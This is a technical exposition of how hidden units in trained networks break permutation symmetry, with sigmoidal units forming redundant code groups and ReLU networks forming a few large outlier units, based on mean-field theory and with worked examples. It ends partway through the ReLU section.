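# Symmetry breaking among hidden units in trained networks: redundant groups of sigmoidal units and sparse groups of ReLU units

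## Interchangeable hidden units and how their responses are described

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of several classes. Its hidden units are small computing elements arranged in layers between the input and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function to that sum and passes the result on. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every number from the layer below. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels of a set of examples.

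Before training, the hidden units in a layer differ only by chance. They have the same connections and activation function, and training applies the same rule to each. After training, they can fall into distinct groups, with some responding to only one class, others to two, and many perhaps to nothing of interest. Explaining how this division of labor arises and what form it takes is a problem for the theory of learning. It also matters for interpreting individual units in a trained network.

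### A small classifier and its symmetry

One hidden layer is enough to pose the problem. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, write the output of such a network for class r as

fᵣ(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢʳ φ(zᵢ(x)), with zᵢ(x) = (1/√N₀) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here x is an input with N₀ components and N is the number of hidden units. The preactivation zᵢ is the weighted sum of the inputs to unit i, and the activation function φ turns it into the unit's activation. The readout weights aᵢʳ, one per class, set the sign and strength of the unit's contribution to each output.

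This report uses three choices of φ. The linear activation, φ(z) = z, leaves the sum unchanged. The sigmoidal activation, φ(z) = ½[1 + erf(√π z/2)], where erf is the error function, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), φ(z) = max(0, z), is zero for negative sums and equal to the sum for positive ones, so unlike the sigmoidal activation it has no upper limit.

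In an example network with two inputs and two ReLU units, unit A has incoming weights (1, −1) and readout weight 2, and unit B has incoming weights (0, 1) and readout weight −1. We ignore the factor 1/√N₀. For the input (3, 1), the activations are 2 and 1, and the output is (2·2 − 1·1)/2 = 1.5. If A and B trade places and each keeps all its weights, the same two terms are added in the opposite order, so the output is unchanged for this and every other input. The units must keep all their weights for this to hold. If A and B trade only their incoming weights, the output for (3, 1) becomes (2·1 − 1·2)/2 = 0, so the function changes.

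This is permutation symmetry, which the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) credits to work by Hecht-Nielsen from 1990. It requires only that all units in the layer use the same φ. A layer of N units has N! orderings that all compute the same function, and for 500 units, N! has 1,135 digits. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses this redundancy to tighten estimates of how complex such networks are.

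Some activation functions add further symmetries. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its readout weights leaves the output unchanged. Linear networks have even more symmetries. Zhao and colleagues show that any invertible mixing of the hidden units preserves the function if the readout weights undo it, so an individual linear unit is little more than a choice of coordinates.

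### Symmetry that breaks by itself

A small grain of iron is the textbook example of what physicists call spontaneous symmetry breaking. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet, and the laws that govern the atoms don't distinguish one direction along the grain from the opposite one. In hot iron the atomic magnets point in all directions and cancel. When the grain cools below about 770 °C with no magnetic field around it, they line up. A random fluctuation determines the direction, so a second grain cooled in the same way may well point the other way. Across many grains the two directions are equally common, so the distribution is as symmetric as the laws. But each grain keeps its own direction, because reversing it would take the atoms through arrangements of much higher energy.

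*Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) describes a still simpler version, in which random noise pushes a particle around a landscape V with two valleys. In the long run, the chance of finding the particle at a given place is proportional to exp(−2V/D), where D is the noise strength. If the valleys are mirror images, this distribution is symmetric for every D. But when the noise is weak, almost all of the probability lies in the valleys and almost none on the ridge between them, and a particle that starts on the left stays there for a very long time.

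In a neural network, the weights correspond to the particle's position. Suppose that in one good solution unit A responds to the first class and unit B to the second. By permutation symmetry, exchanging their roles gives an equally good solution. The distribution over all solutions gives both the same probability, so it makes A and B statistically identical, although any one network is at only one of the two solutions. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the symmetry broken when high barriers separate a typical solution from its permuted copies.

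The two-unit network above illustrates a barrier. Halfway along the straight line between it and its swapped copy, both units have incoming weights (0.5, 0) and readout weight 0.5, and the output for (3, 1) is 0.75 instead of 1.5. This doesn't show that the symmetry is broken, because another path may avoid the region where the output is wrong. Symmetry is broken only if every path is blocked, at least in the limit of a very large network. In a finite network, a swap is possible but extremely rare, like a reversal of magnetization in a finite grain of iron.

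Mere difference between units is not enough. Random initialization gives every unit its own weights, so no two are ever equal, just as the atoms in hot iron never all point the same way at once. What counts is whether the difference lasts. In a linear network that trains with noise, a unit with a large readout weight now may have a small one later, and over a long run each unit passes through the same range of values as every other. The symmetry is then intact, although any snapshot shows a layer of unequal units. In the broken case a unit keeps its role however long the noise acts on it. Initialization still has a part to play, the part of the stray fluctuation in the cooling iron: it can tip a particular unit into one group or another. (A run that is simply too short would look frozen as well, so persistence in a simulation carries more weight when a theory independently predicts the barriers.)

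*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) uses "symmetry breaking" in a different sense, to mean deliberately changing the network's computation so that fewer settings of the weights give the same function. This is closer to putting the iron in an external magnetic field. Spontaneous symmetry breaking, in contrast, leaves the architecture and the N! equivalent orderings of its hidden units unchanged.

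### A distribution over trained networks

Which solutions count as typical depends on how one picks them. A single training run yields one set of weights, and a theory of that run would have to account for every chance event during training. It is easier to study the weight posterior, which is the distribution over networks that very long, noisy training would produce. A network is more probable under the posterior the more closely it fits the training labels and the smaller its weights are.

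With Θ standing for all the weights together, the posterior is

P(Θ) ∝ exp[−L(Θ)/T] · P₀(Θ), with L(Θ) = ½ Σ (target − output)²

where the sum runs over all training examples and all outputs. P₀ is the prior, the distribution the weights would have in the absence of data. It consists of independent Gaussians centered on zero, with variance σₐ² for the readout weights and, in the simplest version, variance 1 for the incoming weights W. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a negative square, so apart from a constant −log P₀ equals Σa²/(2σₐ²) + ΣW²/2. Practitioners know such a penalty on squared weights as weight decay.

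The temperature T sets how strongly training error counts relative to the prior. At high T, even large errors reduce a network's probability only slightly, and the prior dominates. As T approaches zero, the probability concentrates on weight settings that reproduce every training target, provided the network is large enough for such settings to exist. There are then typically a great many of them, and because all have zero error, their relative probabilities depend only on the prior, which is set by weight decay.

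Helias and colleagues show that under gradient descent with weight decay of strength γ and added Gaussian noise of variance D, known as Langevin dynamics, the weights settle into a distribution proportional to exp[−(2/D)L − (γ/D)‖W‖²]. This is exactly the posterior above, with T = D/2 and prior variance D/(2γ). Ordinary training uses a different kind of noise, or none, and stops far sooner, so experiments must determine whether it reaches the same kind of solution.

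Swapping two hidden units leaves the penalty, a sum of squared weights, unchanged, so the posterior has the full permutation symmetry of the network. It lacks the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights changes the penalty.

The factor in front of the sum over units matters as much as the prior. If the N terms in the sum have effectively random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is of order √N. Dividing by √N then gives an output of order 1. A wide network scaled this way can fit its labels through slight adjustments to very many units, whose responses stay close to their random starting values. Theorists call this the lazy regime. Helias and colleagues explain that in the limit of a very wide network with a fixed number of examples, only the readout weights learn, and the inner weights keep their prior distribution.

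Dividing by N shrinks the same random sum to order 1/√N, about 0.045 for 500 units, which is far too small to match a target of 1. For the terms to add up instead of canceling, the activations must align with the readout weights on the training inputs, so the hidden units must respond to features of the task. This is the non-lazy regime, also called rich or mean-field. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, a neuroscience-oriented review, describes the same contrast in terms of the initial weights, with broadly spread weights leading to lazy learning and small weights to rich learning.

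Large readout weights could undo the scaling by 1/N, and under the posterior they would grow with the number P of training examples. To prevent this, van Meegen and Sompolinsky tighten the prior on the readout weights as the training set grows; with one hidden layer, σₐ² = 1/P. They also divide the temperature by N, since the 1/N in the output makes the gradient of the loss small, and then let N, N₀ and P go to infinity together while the numbers of classes and layers stay fixed. The tightened prior is the most questionable of these steps. It amounts to weight decay whose strength depends on the size of the data set, which they say is not common practice, and they suspect that this is why earlier work had not found the patterns they describe.

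### Codes and coding schemes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky summarize a unit's responses to hundreds of inputs by the subset of classes that activate it, and call this subset the unit's code. With three classes, a unit with code 1-1-0 is active on inputs from the first two and inactive on inputs from the third, while a unit with code 1-0-0 is active only on inputs from the first. The codes found across a population of units make up its coding scheme.

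In redundant coding, a large fraction of the units shares each code. For example, about 200 out of 500 units might have the code 1-1-0, and losing any one of them would have little effect. In sparse coding, only a few units have codes, and the responses of the rest carry little information about the class. Losing one of those few could leave the network unable to recognize a class. In analog coding, every unit responds to every class with graded strength, so a list of ones and zeros can't usefully describe the responses.

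Neuroscientists have long used the word "sparse" differently. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, like most of that literature, calls a code sparse if the activity of a small proportion of neurons represents the information, though it notes that definitions vary. A layer of 500 units with ten devoted to each of 50 classes is sparse in this sense, because only 2 percent of the units are active at a time, but not by van Meegen and Sompolinsky's definition, because every unit has a code.

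### What the kernel leaves out

Researchers more often summarize a hidden layer by its kernel, the average overlap of the activations on two inputs x and x′:

K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ φ(zᵢ(x)) φ(zᵢ(x′))

Describing a hidden layer by its kernel is reasonable because the kernel determines the statistics of the output in wide networks. But the kernel averages over the hidden units, so it does not specify how individual units respond, which is what the coding scheme describes.

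Suppose two networks each have N = 500 hidden units, with activations of 1 (active) or 0 (inactive), and receive inputs from two classes. In the first network, each class activates a single, different unit, and the other 498 remain inactive. Two inputs from the same class share one active unit, so their overlap is 1/500. In the second network, each class activates a different half of the layer, so two inputs from the same class share 250 active units and their overlap is 250/500 = 1/2. Inputs from different classes have zero overlap in both networks. When the inputs are sorted by class, the two kernel matrices have the same pattern of two diagonal blocks and differ only by a factor of 250.

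Even the constant is not a reliable clue. If each of the two lone units in the first network has an activation of √250, about 15.8, the kernels become identical. This is possible for ReLU units but not for sigmoidal units, whose activations cannot exceed 1.

The limitation extends beyond this formula. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that many common measures of similarity between representations depend on the activations only through these overlaps. The overlaps stay the same when the units are reordered or the activations are rotated in any way, even though a rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of several and would make a clean set of codes unrecognizable.

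The function a network computes also does not determine its kernel. Adding a unit with zero readout weights, or splitting a unit into two copies that divide its readout weight between them, changes the overlaps but not the output. Theiss and colleagues use such changes to construct networks that compute exactly the same function but have almost uncorrelated overlap matrices. They also find conditions under which choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom. The Gaussian prior similarly favors small weights, although the posterior is a distribution over weights rather than only the smallest-weight solution. Describing what hidden units do therefore requires stating how the weights were obtained and examining the units individually.

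### A task with three classes

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky use an artificial task to minimize the data's influence on the coding schemes they study. The training inputs are mutually orthogonal, so no input resembles another. The labels are random, with the three classes making up fixed shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of the inputs. The main nonlinear examples use 500 inputs with 520 components each, which is enough for all 500 to be orthogonal.

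Such data contain no pattern from which to generalize, so a network can only memorize them. If its hidden units still respond class by class, the similarity of the inputs cannot be the reason. The unequal shares also set the first class apart from the other two, which are equivalent to each other, so a theory of the task must treat those two alike.

The network has one output per class, and the target for the correct class is 1. The target for the other two outputs depends on the activation function: 0 for linear networks, 1/2 for sigmoidal networks and −1/2 for ReLU networks. Comparisons between activation functions on this task are therefore not perfectly controlled, and in sigmoidal networks the set of codes changes with the target for the incorrect classes.

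In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), van Meegen and Sompolinsky chiefly argue that the activation function determines how the units of a non-lazy network represent the classes. In their account, linear networks show analog coding, while in sigmoidal and ReLU networks the symmetry among the units breaks spontaneously. Sigmoidal units then form large groups with the same code, whereas in a ReLU network a few units represent the classes and the responses of the rest depend little on class.

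## Mean-field theory: why sigmoidal units split into redundant groups

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky derive both analog coding in linear networks and redundant coding in sigmoidal networks from the same calculation. It reduces the posterior over all the weights of a wide network to the distribution of a single hidden unit and its readout weights. The units form a continuum when the distribution of readout weights has one broad peak and fall into groups when it has several narrow peaks.

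### From coupled units to a shared field

With one hidden layer, the training loss depends on the incoming weights only through the preactivations they produce on the training inputs, so the calculation starts by replacing each unit's N₀ incoming weights with its P preactivations z₁, …, z_P, one per training example. The weights have a Gaussian prior, so the preactivations do too, with covariance K₀ = XᵀX/N₀, where the columns of X are the training inputs. For orthogonal inputs of squared length N₀, K₀ is the identity matrix, so before training a unit's preactivations on different inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1.

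The squared error couples the units because each output is a sum over all units, and squaring the sum multiplies every unit's contribution by every other's. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) write out these cross terms for a network with one output and point out that the best weights for each unit therefore depend on the weights of all the others, so the posterior is not a product of independent terms.

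A standard identity removes the square at the price of a new variable t. For one example and one output, with target y and network output f,

exp[−N(y − f)²/(2T)] ∝ ∫ dt exp{N[Tt²/2 − t(y − f)]}

where t runs along the imaginary axis. (The N in the exponent on the left comes from dividing the temperature by N.) The output now appears only to the first power. Since Nf is simply the sum of aφ(z) over the units, the exponential of that sum is a product with one factor per unit. Using one such variable tₖʳ for each training example k and output r gives every unit the same distribution,

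P(a, z) ∝ P₀(a) P₀(z) exp[Σₖ (a·tₖ) φ(zₖ)]

Here a is the unit's readout vector, with one component per class, and tₖ is a vector of the same length. For a given t, the units no longer influence each other. The same field acts on all of them, making a unit more likely to be active on example k if its readout vector points along tₖ and less likely if it points the opposite way.

It remains to find t. After averaging over the units, the exponent is −N times a function E(t) of the field alone, so for large N the integral comes almost entirely from the neighborhood of a stationary point of E(t). This is the saddle-point approximation. Setting the derivatives of E(t) to zero gives

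yₖʳ = ⟨aʳ φ(zₖ)⟩ + T tₖʳ

for every example and output, where the angle brackets denote an average over the single-unit distribution. That average is the output of the network. The field tₖʳ is therefore the error that remains on the example, divided by the temperature. At T = 0.0001, for instance, a field of 4 goes with an error of 0.0004. As T approaches zero the error vanishes, but the field stays finite, at whatever strength an exact fit takes.

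This is a mean-field theory because the units respond to a field that their own average response has to reproduce. Göring and colleagues arrive at the same kind of equation more directly, by replacing the influence of the other units on a given unit with its average, then iterating until the assumed average matches the resulting one. (They also warn that "mean-field" in this literature can refer either to this approximation or to the scaling of the output by 1/N.) *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) adopts the standard mean-field limit from earlier work, in which the distribution of units converges to a single law that depends on the data. Units that follow a single law can still differ, since 500 draws from a law with two separate peaks will form two groups.

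### Why the readout prior has to tighten

The field term in a unit's distribution is a sum over P examples, so it grows with the training set, while a fixed-variance prior on the readout weights does not. More data therefore favors larger readout weights. In a linear network with one hidden layer, van Meegen and Sompolinsky find that the variance of these weights grows as √P, so a typical weight grows as P^(1/4), a factor of about 15 for 50,000 examples.

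Such growth would undo the scaling by 1/N. If the readout weights are 15 times larger, the class-dependent part of the preactivations can be 15 times smaller and the outputs will still match the targets.

Setting σₐ² = 1/P makes the prior's penalty on a readout vector P|a|²/2, which grows as fast with P as the field term does. The readout weights stay of order 1, and the class-dependent responses of the hidden units must too. Helias and colleagues mention a limit of this kind in a single sentence, describing very weak readout weights that concentrate and inner representations that depend on the activation function. In linear networks with L hidden layers, it is enough to shrink σₐ² more slowly, in proportion to P^(−1/L), while sigmoidal networks keep the 1/P scaling at every depth.

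### Linear units: one broad peak

When φ(z) = z, the exponent in the single-unit distribution is quadratic in a and z together, and both are Gaussian. Averaging over the preactivations leaves

P(a) ∝ exp[−½ aᵀ(P·I − tᵀK₀t)a]

where I is the identity matrix and t is now the whole table of field values, with a row for each example and a column for each output. The distribution has its only peak at a = 0. If the field is weak, the bracket is of order P, and the readout weights are of order 1/√P, which is too small to produce the targets. The saddle-point equation therefore requires a field strong enough for tᵀK₀t to cancel P almost completely. What remains of the bracket is of order 1, so the readout weights spread over a wide range. For large P their covariance matrix U satisfies

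U² = YᵀK₀⁻¹Y/P

where Y is the table of targets.

For example, the three-class task has orthogonal inputs, and its linear version has targets of 1 and 0, so YᵀY/P is a diagonal matrix containing the class shares 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The variances of the readout weights are the square roots of these shares, about 0.71 for the first class and 0.5 for the other two. Given a unit's readout vector, its preactivation on an input from class r has mean aʳ/Uᵣᵣ and variance 1. A unit with readout weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.1) therefore has mean preactivations of 1.1, −0.6 and 0.2 on the three classes. Other units have different means, and all values in between are possible, so the coding is analog and no barrier keeps a unit at its current values.

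The hidden layer has still learned much about the task. Training changes the kernel of the preactivations from K₀ to K₀ + YU⁻¹Yᵀ, which raises the overlap between two different inputs of the same class from zero to 1.4 for the first class and 2 for the others.

Surprisingly, this has no effect on the mean prediction. A new input x does not appear in the training loss. Once the preactivations on the training inputs are given, the preactivation on x follows the same Gaussian rule as before training, with mean k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹z, where k₀(x) lists the overlaps of x with the training inputs. Multiplying by the readout weights and averaging over the units replaces z by the targets, since ⟨aʳzₖ⟩ = yₖʳ in a network that fits its data. The result is

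fᵣ(x) = k₀(x)ᵀK₀⁻¹yᵣ

which is also the mean prediction of a network with random, untrained features. Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had already found this mean for lazy linear networks, where learning only rescales the variance of the prediction around it. In the non-lazy regime with one hidden layer, the variance itself drops to order 1/N. For 500 units and an unfamiliar input orthogonal to the training set, the first output differs between posterior samples by only about 0.04. The expected squared error on new inputs does fall, but only because networks sampled from the posterior agree with one another more closely. Their average prediction is no better than before.

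### Sigmoidal units: a few allowed readout vectors

For a nonlinear activation function, averaging over the preactivations gives

P(a) ∝ exp[−P E(a)], with E(a) = ½|a|² − (1/P) log⟨exp[Σₖ (a·tₖ) φ(zₖ)]⟩₀

where ⟨…⟩₀ is an average over the Gaussian prior of the preactivations. E(a) is the energy of a single unit, in the physicist's sense that low energy means high probability. It is a different quantity from E(t), which belongs to the whole network.

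In the linear case, E(a) is quadratic, so it either has one minimum or is flat, and fitting the targets makes it almost flat. In the sigmoidal case, the activation has an upper limit, so at large |a| the logarithm grows at most in proportion to |a| and the ½|a|² term makes the energy rise. Closer to the origin, the logarithm can grow faster than ½|a|² and create several separate minima.

The factor P in front of E(a) then does the rest. For large P, practically all of the probability lies at the lowest points:

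P(a) = Σᵧ Pᵧ δ(a − aᵧ)

The delta functions δ mean that a unit's readout vector can take only a few values aᵧ. The units with value aᵧ form a group that contains a fraction Pᵧ of the layer. The coding is redundant because this fraction stays finite however wide the layer is. For a finite training set, the delta functions broaden into narrow Gaussians with a width of order 1/√P.

Every minimum satisfies

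aᵧ = (1/P) Σₖ tₖ ⟨φ(zₖ)⟩ᵧ

where the average is over units in group γ. The equation describes a feedback loop. Suppose that a unit is slightly more active on inputs from the first class than on the rest. The sum on the right then tilts its readout vector toward the field on those inputs. That increases a·tₖ for the whole class, which makes the unit more active on all of its members, and this tilts the readout vector further. The loop comes to rest when the activations are close to their limit and the prior stops the readout weights from growing. Another subset of classes can support itself in the same way, with a different readout vector. A unit's readout vector and its code therefore go together.

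The preactivations themselves remain noisy. With orthogonal inputs their distribution in a unit with readout vector a is a product of factors

P(zₖ | a) ∝ exp[−zₖ²/2 + (a·tₖ) φ(zₖ)]

and nothing in this exponent grows with P or N. Units in the same group have the same average response to an input, but their individual preactivations scatter around it however large the network becomes.

### A worked example with threshold units

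In the three-class task, E(a) depends on three readout weights and has to be minimized numerically. A simpler case can be solved almost by hand. Its hidden units have a hard threshold, so φ(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The inputs are orthogonal and split evenly into two classes, and the single output has a target of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. By symmetry, the field is +τ on the positive class and −τ on the negative class.

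Under the prior, a unit is active on any given input with probability 1/2. The average of exp(atφ) is then (1 + eᵃᵗ)/2, where t is +τ on half of the inputs and −τ on the other half. The energy becomes

E(a) = a²/2 − ½ log[(1 + e^(aτ))/2] − ½ log[(1 + e^(−aτ))/2] = a²/2 − log cosh(aτ/2)

This function also appears in the mean-field theory of magnets. Its minima satisfy a = (τ/2) tanh(aτ/2). Near a = 0 the energy is approximately (1 − τ²/4)a²/2, so for τ up to 2 the only minimum is at zero. For τ above 2, zero becomes a local maximum, with a minimum on either side.

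The targets determine how strong the field is. If half of the units are at each minimum, ±a, the output on a positive input is (a/2) tanh(aτ/2), which equals a²/τ. Together with the saddle-point equation this gives 1 = a²/τ + Tτ. Lowering the temperature strengthens the field and deepens the minima:

| Temperature T | Field τ | Readout weights at the minima | Output on a positive input | Height of the hill, E(0) − E(a) |
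|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | no hill |
| 0.21 | 2.5 | ±1.10 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | 3.0 | ±1.46 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 4.0 | ±2.00 | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Above T = 1/2 the units do not divide into groups. Sampled sigmoidal networks also lose their code when the temperature is too high. At zero temperature the fit is exact, with τ ≈ 4.0 and a ≈ ±2.0. A unit with readout weight +2 is active on 99.97 percent of the positive inputs and 0.03 percent of the negative ones, and a unit with readout weight −2 does the reverse. On a positive input, half of the layer contributes +2 and the other half almost nothing, so the layer's average is 1. With 500 training examples, the readout weights within each group differ by about 0.045.

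Each hidden unit is like a separate magnet with P atoms, which correspond to the unit's responses to the P training inputs. The unit's readout weight couples the atoms, and the two directions of magnetization correspond to the two codes. In this analogy, every unit at the exact fit is at a quarter of the magnet's critical temperature, where alignment is nearly perfect.

Splitting into groups doesn't by itself improve the predictions. In the example, the mean output is exactly 1/3 for a new input at 60 degrees to one positive training input and at right angles to all the others. A network of the same threshold units with untrained incoming weights predicts the same value. The two predictions can differ for inputs that resemble many training examples at once.

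### Why one group is not enough

The targets prevent all of the units from settling at the same minimum. Sigmoidal and threshold activations are never negative, so if every unit had the same readout weight, the output would have the sign of that weight on every input and could not be +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

This argument does not apply directly to the sigmoidal version of the three-class task, where the targets, 1 and ½, are all positive, but a more general one does. If all units had the same readout vector, the three outputs would be in the same proportion for every input. The targets are (1, ½, ½) for the first class, (½, 1, ½) for the second and (½, ½, 1) for the third. These vectors are linearly independent, so the network needs at least three groups.

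Three codes would be enough for this task, but the theory predicts four. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky find several fields t that satisfy all the equations, some with three codes and one with four. The relative probability of two solutions is exp(−N ΔE), where ΔE is the difference in the energy E(t) of the whole network. With N = 500 units, even a small difference rules out all but the lowest-energy solution, which has four codes. The number of codes a task requires therefore doesn't reliably predict how many a network will have.

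ReLU activations are also never negative, so the same constraint applies to a ReLU network, but a few ReLU units with very large weights can satisfy it.

### Why the minima are almost equally deep

The share of units in group γ is proportional to exp[−P E(aᵧ)]. If one minimum were higher than another by 0.1, with P = 500 examples its group would be smaller by a factor of e⁵⁰, about 10²², and a layer of ordinary size would have no units in that group. Several groups can therefore coexist only if their energies differ by at most order 1/P.

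In the example with targets +1 and −1, this near-equality is expected because the two minima mirror each other. But van Meegen and Sompolinsky note that it also occurs between codes that are not related by symmetry, and that the field and the readout vectors must then be precisely tuned.

The tuning is less surprising when the targets differ in size. Suppose the units are still threshold units and the two classes are still equal, but the targets are +1 and −½. The minima are equally deep only if the field has almost the same strength on both classes. Fitting the targets then requires a field of about 3.1 and readout weights of about ±1.53, with 66 percent of the units having the positive weight and 34 percent the negative one. With 500 examples, this ratio of nearly two to one corresponds to an energy difference of (ln 2)/500, or 0.0014. A field that is stronger by 0.002 on the positive class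 is enough to produce this difference.

If the field were stronger there by 0.1, practically every unit would have the positive readout weight, and the output on the negative class would be near 0 instead of −½. But the field is the remaining error divided by the temperature, so at a temperature close to zero, an error that large would produce an enormous field on the negative class and drive units back to the other group. The only consistent solution has both groups in the right proportion. Similarly, in a sealed bottle partly filled with water, the pressure settles where water evaporates and condenses at equal rates, and the size of the bottle and the amount of water in it determine how much stays liquid.

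*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) also describes near-equal minima in networks that learn modular arithmetic. In its "mixed phase", all the minima hold a noticeable share of the probability. Their negative log-probabilities differ only by amounts of order 1, which is equivalent to a difference of order 1/P in E(a).

### Frozen codes in the last layer, drifting codes below it

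To change its code, a unit in the last hidden layer has to move its readout vector from one minimum of E(a) to another, and the hill between them has a height of P times the difference in energy. In the threshold example with 500 training examples this is 500 × 1.31 ≈ 656. A readout weight at the top of the hill is less probable than one at the bottom by a factor of about 10²⁸⁵. No run of any length would show a crossing. With ten training examples the factor would be only about 500,000, so it is the size of the training set that freezes a unit, at least as long as the field stays the same. (In the theory, P and N grow together, which is why a very wide network is also a frozen one.)

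To exchange two units with different codes, both must cross the barrier between those codes. This barrier separates a typical solution from its permuted copies and breaks the permutation symmetry. Noise in the preactivations does not help a unit cross this barrier, because it makes individual responses fluctuate but hardly changes the readout vector, which sums over all P responses.

Units in lower layers have no readout weights of their own. Each sends N outgoing weights to the next layer, and the calculation averages over them. What remains is the kernel of the layer, together with a second field, K̃, that acts on pairs of examples. A unit in such a layer has the distribution

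P(z) ∝ P₀(z) exp[½ φ(z)ᵀ K̃ φ(z)]

so the field makes it more probable that the unit is active on both members of a pair, or less, depending on the pair. In their numerical solutions van Meegen and Sompolinsky find that K̃ has only a few large eigenvalues, all of them positive. In that case a mathematical identity turns the exponent into an average over an auxiliary vector that enters the equations just as a readout vector does. It, too, concentrates on a few values. The preactivations therefore have several modes, each with its own code, and the lower layer is also redundant.

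The auxiliary vector, however, is not a weight of the network. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky argue that this explains why, in their simulations of sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers, units in the first layer switch codes during sampling but units in the second never do. In the second layer, the sampler also changes the readout weights, whose distribution splits into disconnected pieces. In the first layer, it samples only the preactivations, whose distribution has several modes but, according to them, no gaps between them. Units can move between modes while the fraction of units with each code stays the same, and the weights into the next layer change to match.

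This is the least secure part of the theory. In the threshold example, averaging over the readout weight does not remove the barrier: a unit halfway between the two codes, active on as many positive inputs as negative ones, is still less probable by a factor of roughly e^(1.31P). Drift therefore requires several modes that overlap or lie close enough together for the sampler to move between them. The evidence that they do comes more from the simulations than from the derivation.

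### What the saddle-point step assumes

The saddle-point approximation is safe when the number of integration variables stays fixed while the large parameter in the exponent grows, but here they grow together. The field t has one component for each training example and output, so 500 examples and three classes give 1,500 components, while the large parameter is N = 500. Because the number of examples P grows in proportion to N, the ratio of components to N stays at 3 however large the network is. The problem is worse for deeper networks, where the calculation also integrates over a kernel for each lower layer. With 500 examples, each kernel has 125,250 independent entries.

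*High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) studies integrals of exp[−λf(x)] over d variables. Earlier rigorous expansions required d²/λ to vanish. The paper proves an expansion of the logarithm of the integral that holds arbitrarily close to the point where d/λ stops vanishing. Past that point the probability generally no longer concentrates near the minimum of f, and there is no reason to expect the derivatives at the minimum to determine the integral. A ratio of 3 is clearly past that point, and the theorem does not cover the integral over t anyway, because it concerns real integrals with a single minimum. Katsevich and Katsevich note that physicists commonly proceed regardless and check afterwards that the terms they dropped are small.

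Van Meegen and Sompolinsky call the step ad hoc and test it where they can, which is in the linear case. There the method of Li and Sompolinsky offers another route: integrate out the weights layer by layer, starting from the readout. This leaves one small matrix per layer, with a row and a column for each output, and its size does not grow with P or N. A saddle-point approximation for so few variables is unobjectionable. For one hidden layer the two routes give

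U = σₐ² + σₐ² U⁻¹YᵀK₀⁻¹Y (integrating over the field)

U = σₐ² − (P/N)σₐ² + σₐ² U⁻¹YᵀK₀⁻¹Y (integrating layer by layer)

The first equation lacks the P/N term, so the saddle-point approximation over the field is wrong in general. The error is small with the tightened prior because σₐ² = 1/P, so the first term and the missing one both vanish for large P, and the last term, which is of order 1, is the same in both equations. For the first class of the three-class task with 500 units and 500 examples, the first equation gives a readout weight variance of 0.708 and the second gives 0.707. The two approaches also agree on the mean prediction and, for large P, on the kernels.

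Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give no second derivation of this kind for sigmoidal networks. The orthogonal inputs of the three-class task help because all inputs of a class are equivalent, so the field at the saddle point has only one value per class and output, but the field can still fluctuate in all 1,500 directions. For images, whose inputs do overlap, they make the further approximation of replacing the distribution of a unit's preactivations with its most probable point. They justify this by the pronounced means they see in sampled networks, even though their own theory predicts that the scatter around those means persists at any size. Unlike the linear results, the predicted readout vectors and group sizes for sigmoidal units therefore depend on comparison with sampled networks for support.

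## Mean-field theory: why a few ReLU units carry the classes

A ReLU unit responds to the same kind of field as a sigmoidal unit, and its activation and readout weights reinforce each other in the same way. But its activation has no upper limit, so only the Gaussian prior on the weights can stop both from growing. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky find a solution in which a few units grow so large that they produce nearly all of the class-dependent output.

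### Outliers and bulk

In this solution, almost all units belong to the bulk and share the same readout vector a₀, with entries of order 1. The other n units are outliers, whose readout weights and activations both grow as √N, which is about 22 for N = 500.

The two square roots cancel the factor 1/N in the output. An outlier with readout vector √N ā and preactivation √N z̄ contributes

(1/N) · √N ā · φ(√N z̄) = ā φ(z̄)

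which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. This step relies on a property of ReLU called homogeneity: multiplying the preactivation by a positive number multiplies the activation by the same number. A bulk unit contributes only about 1/N, but there are nearly N of them, so the bulk as a whole also matters. On training example k, the network fits the target vector yₖ if

yₖ = Σᵢ āᵢ φ(z̄ᵢₖ) + (1 − n/N) a₀ ⟨φ(zₖ)⟩ + T tₖ

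where the sum runs over the outliers and the angle brackets denote an average over the bulk.

To find the outliers' weights, van Meegen and Sompolinsky separate n units from the rest before they make the saddle-point approximation. For orthogonal inputs, the log-probability of an outlier is then N times

−P|ā|²/2 − |z̄|²/2 + Σₖ (ā·tₖ) φ(z̄ₖ)

The factor N concentrates the probability at a stationary point, where

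ā = (1/P) Σₖ tₖ φ(z̄ₖ), and z̄ₖ = ā·tₖ on every input that activates the unit

An outlier's preactivations scatter by an amount of order 1, as those of sigmoidal units do, but next to √N this is negligible.

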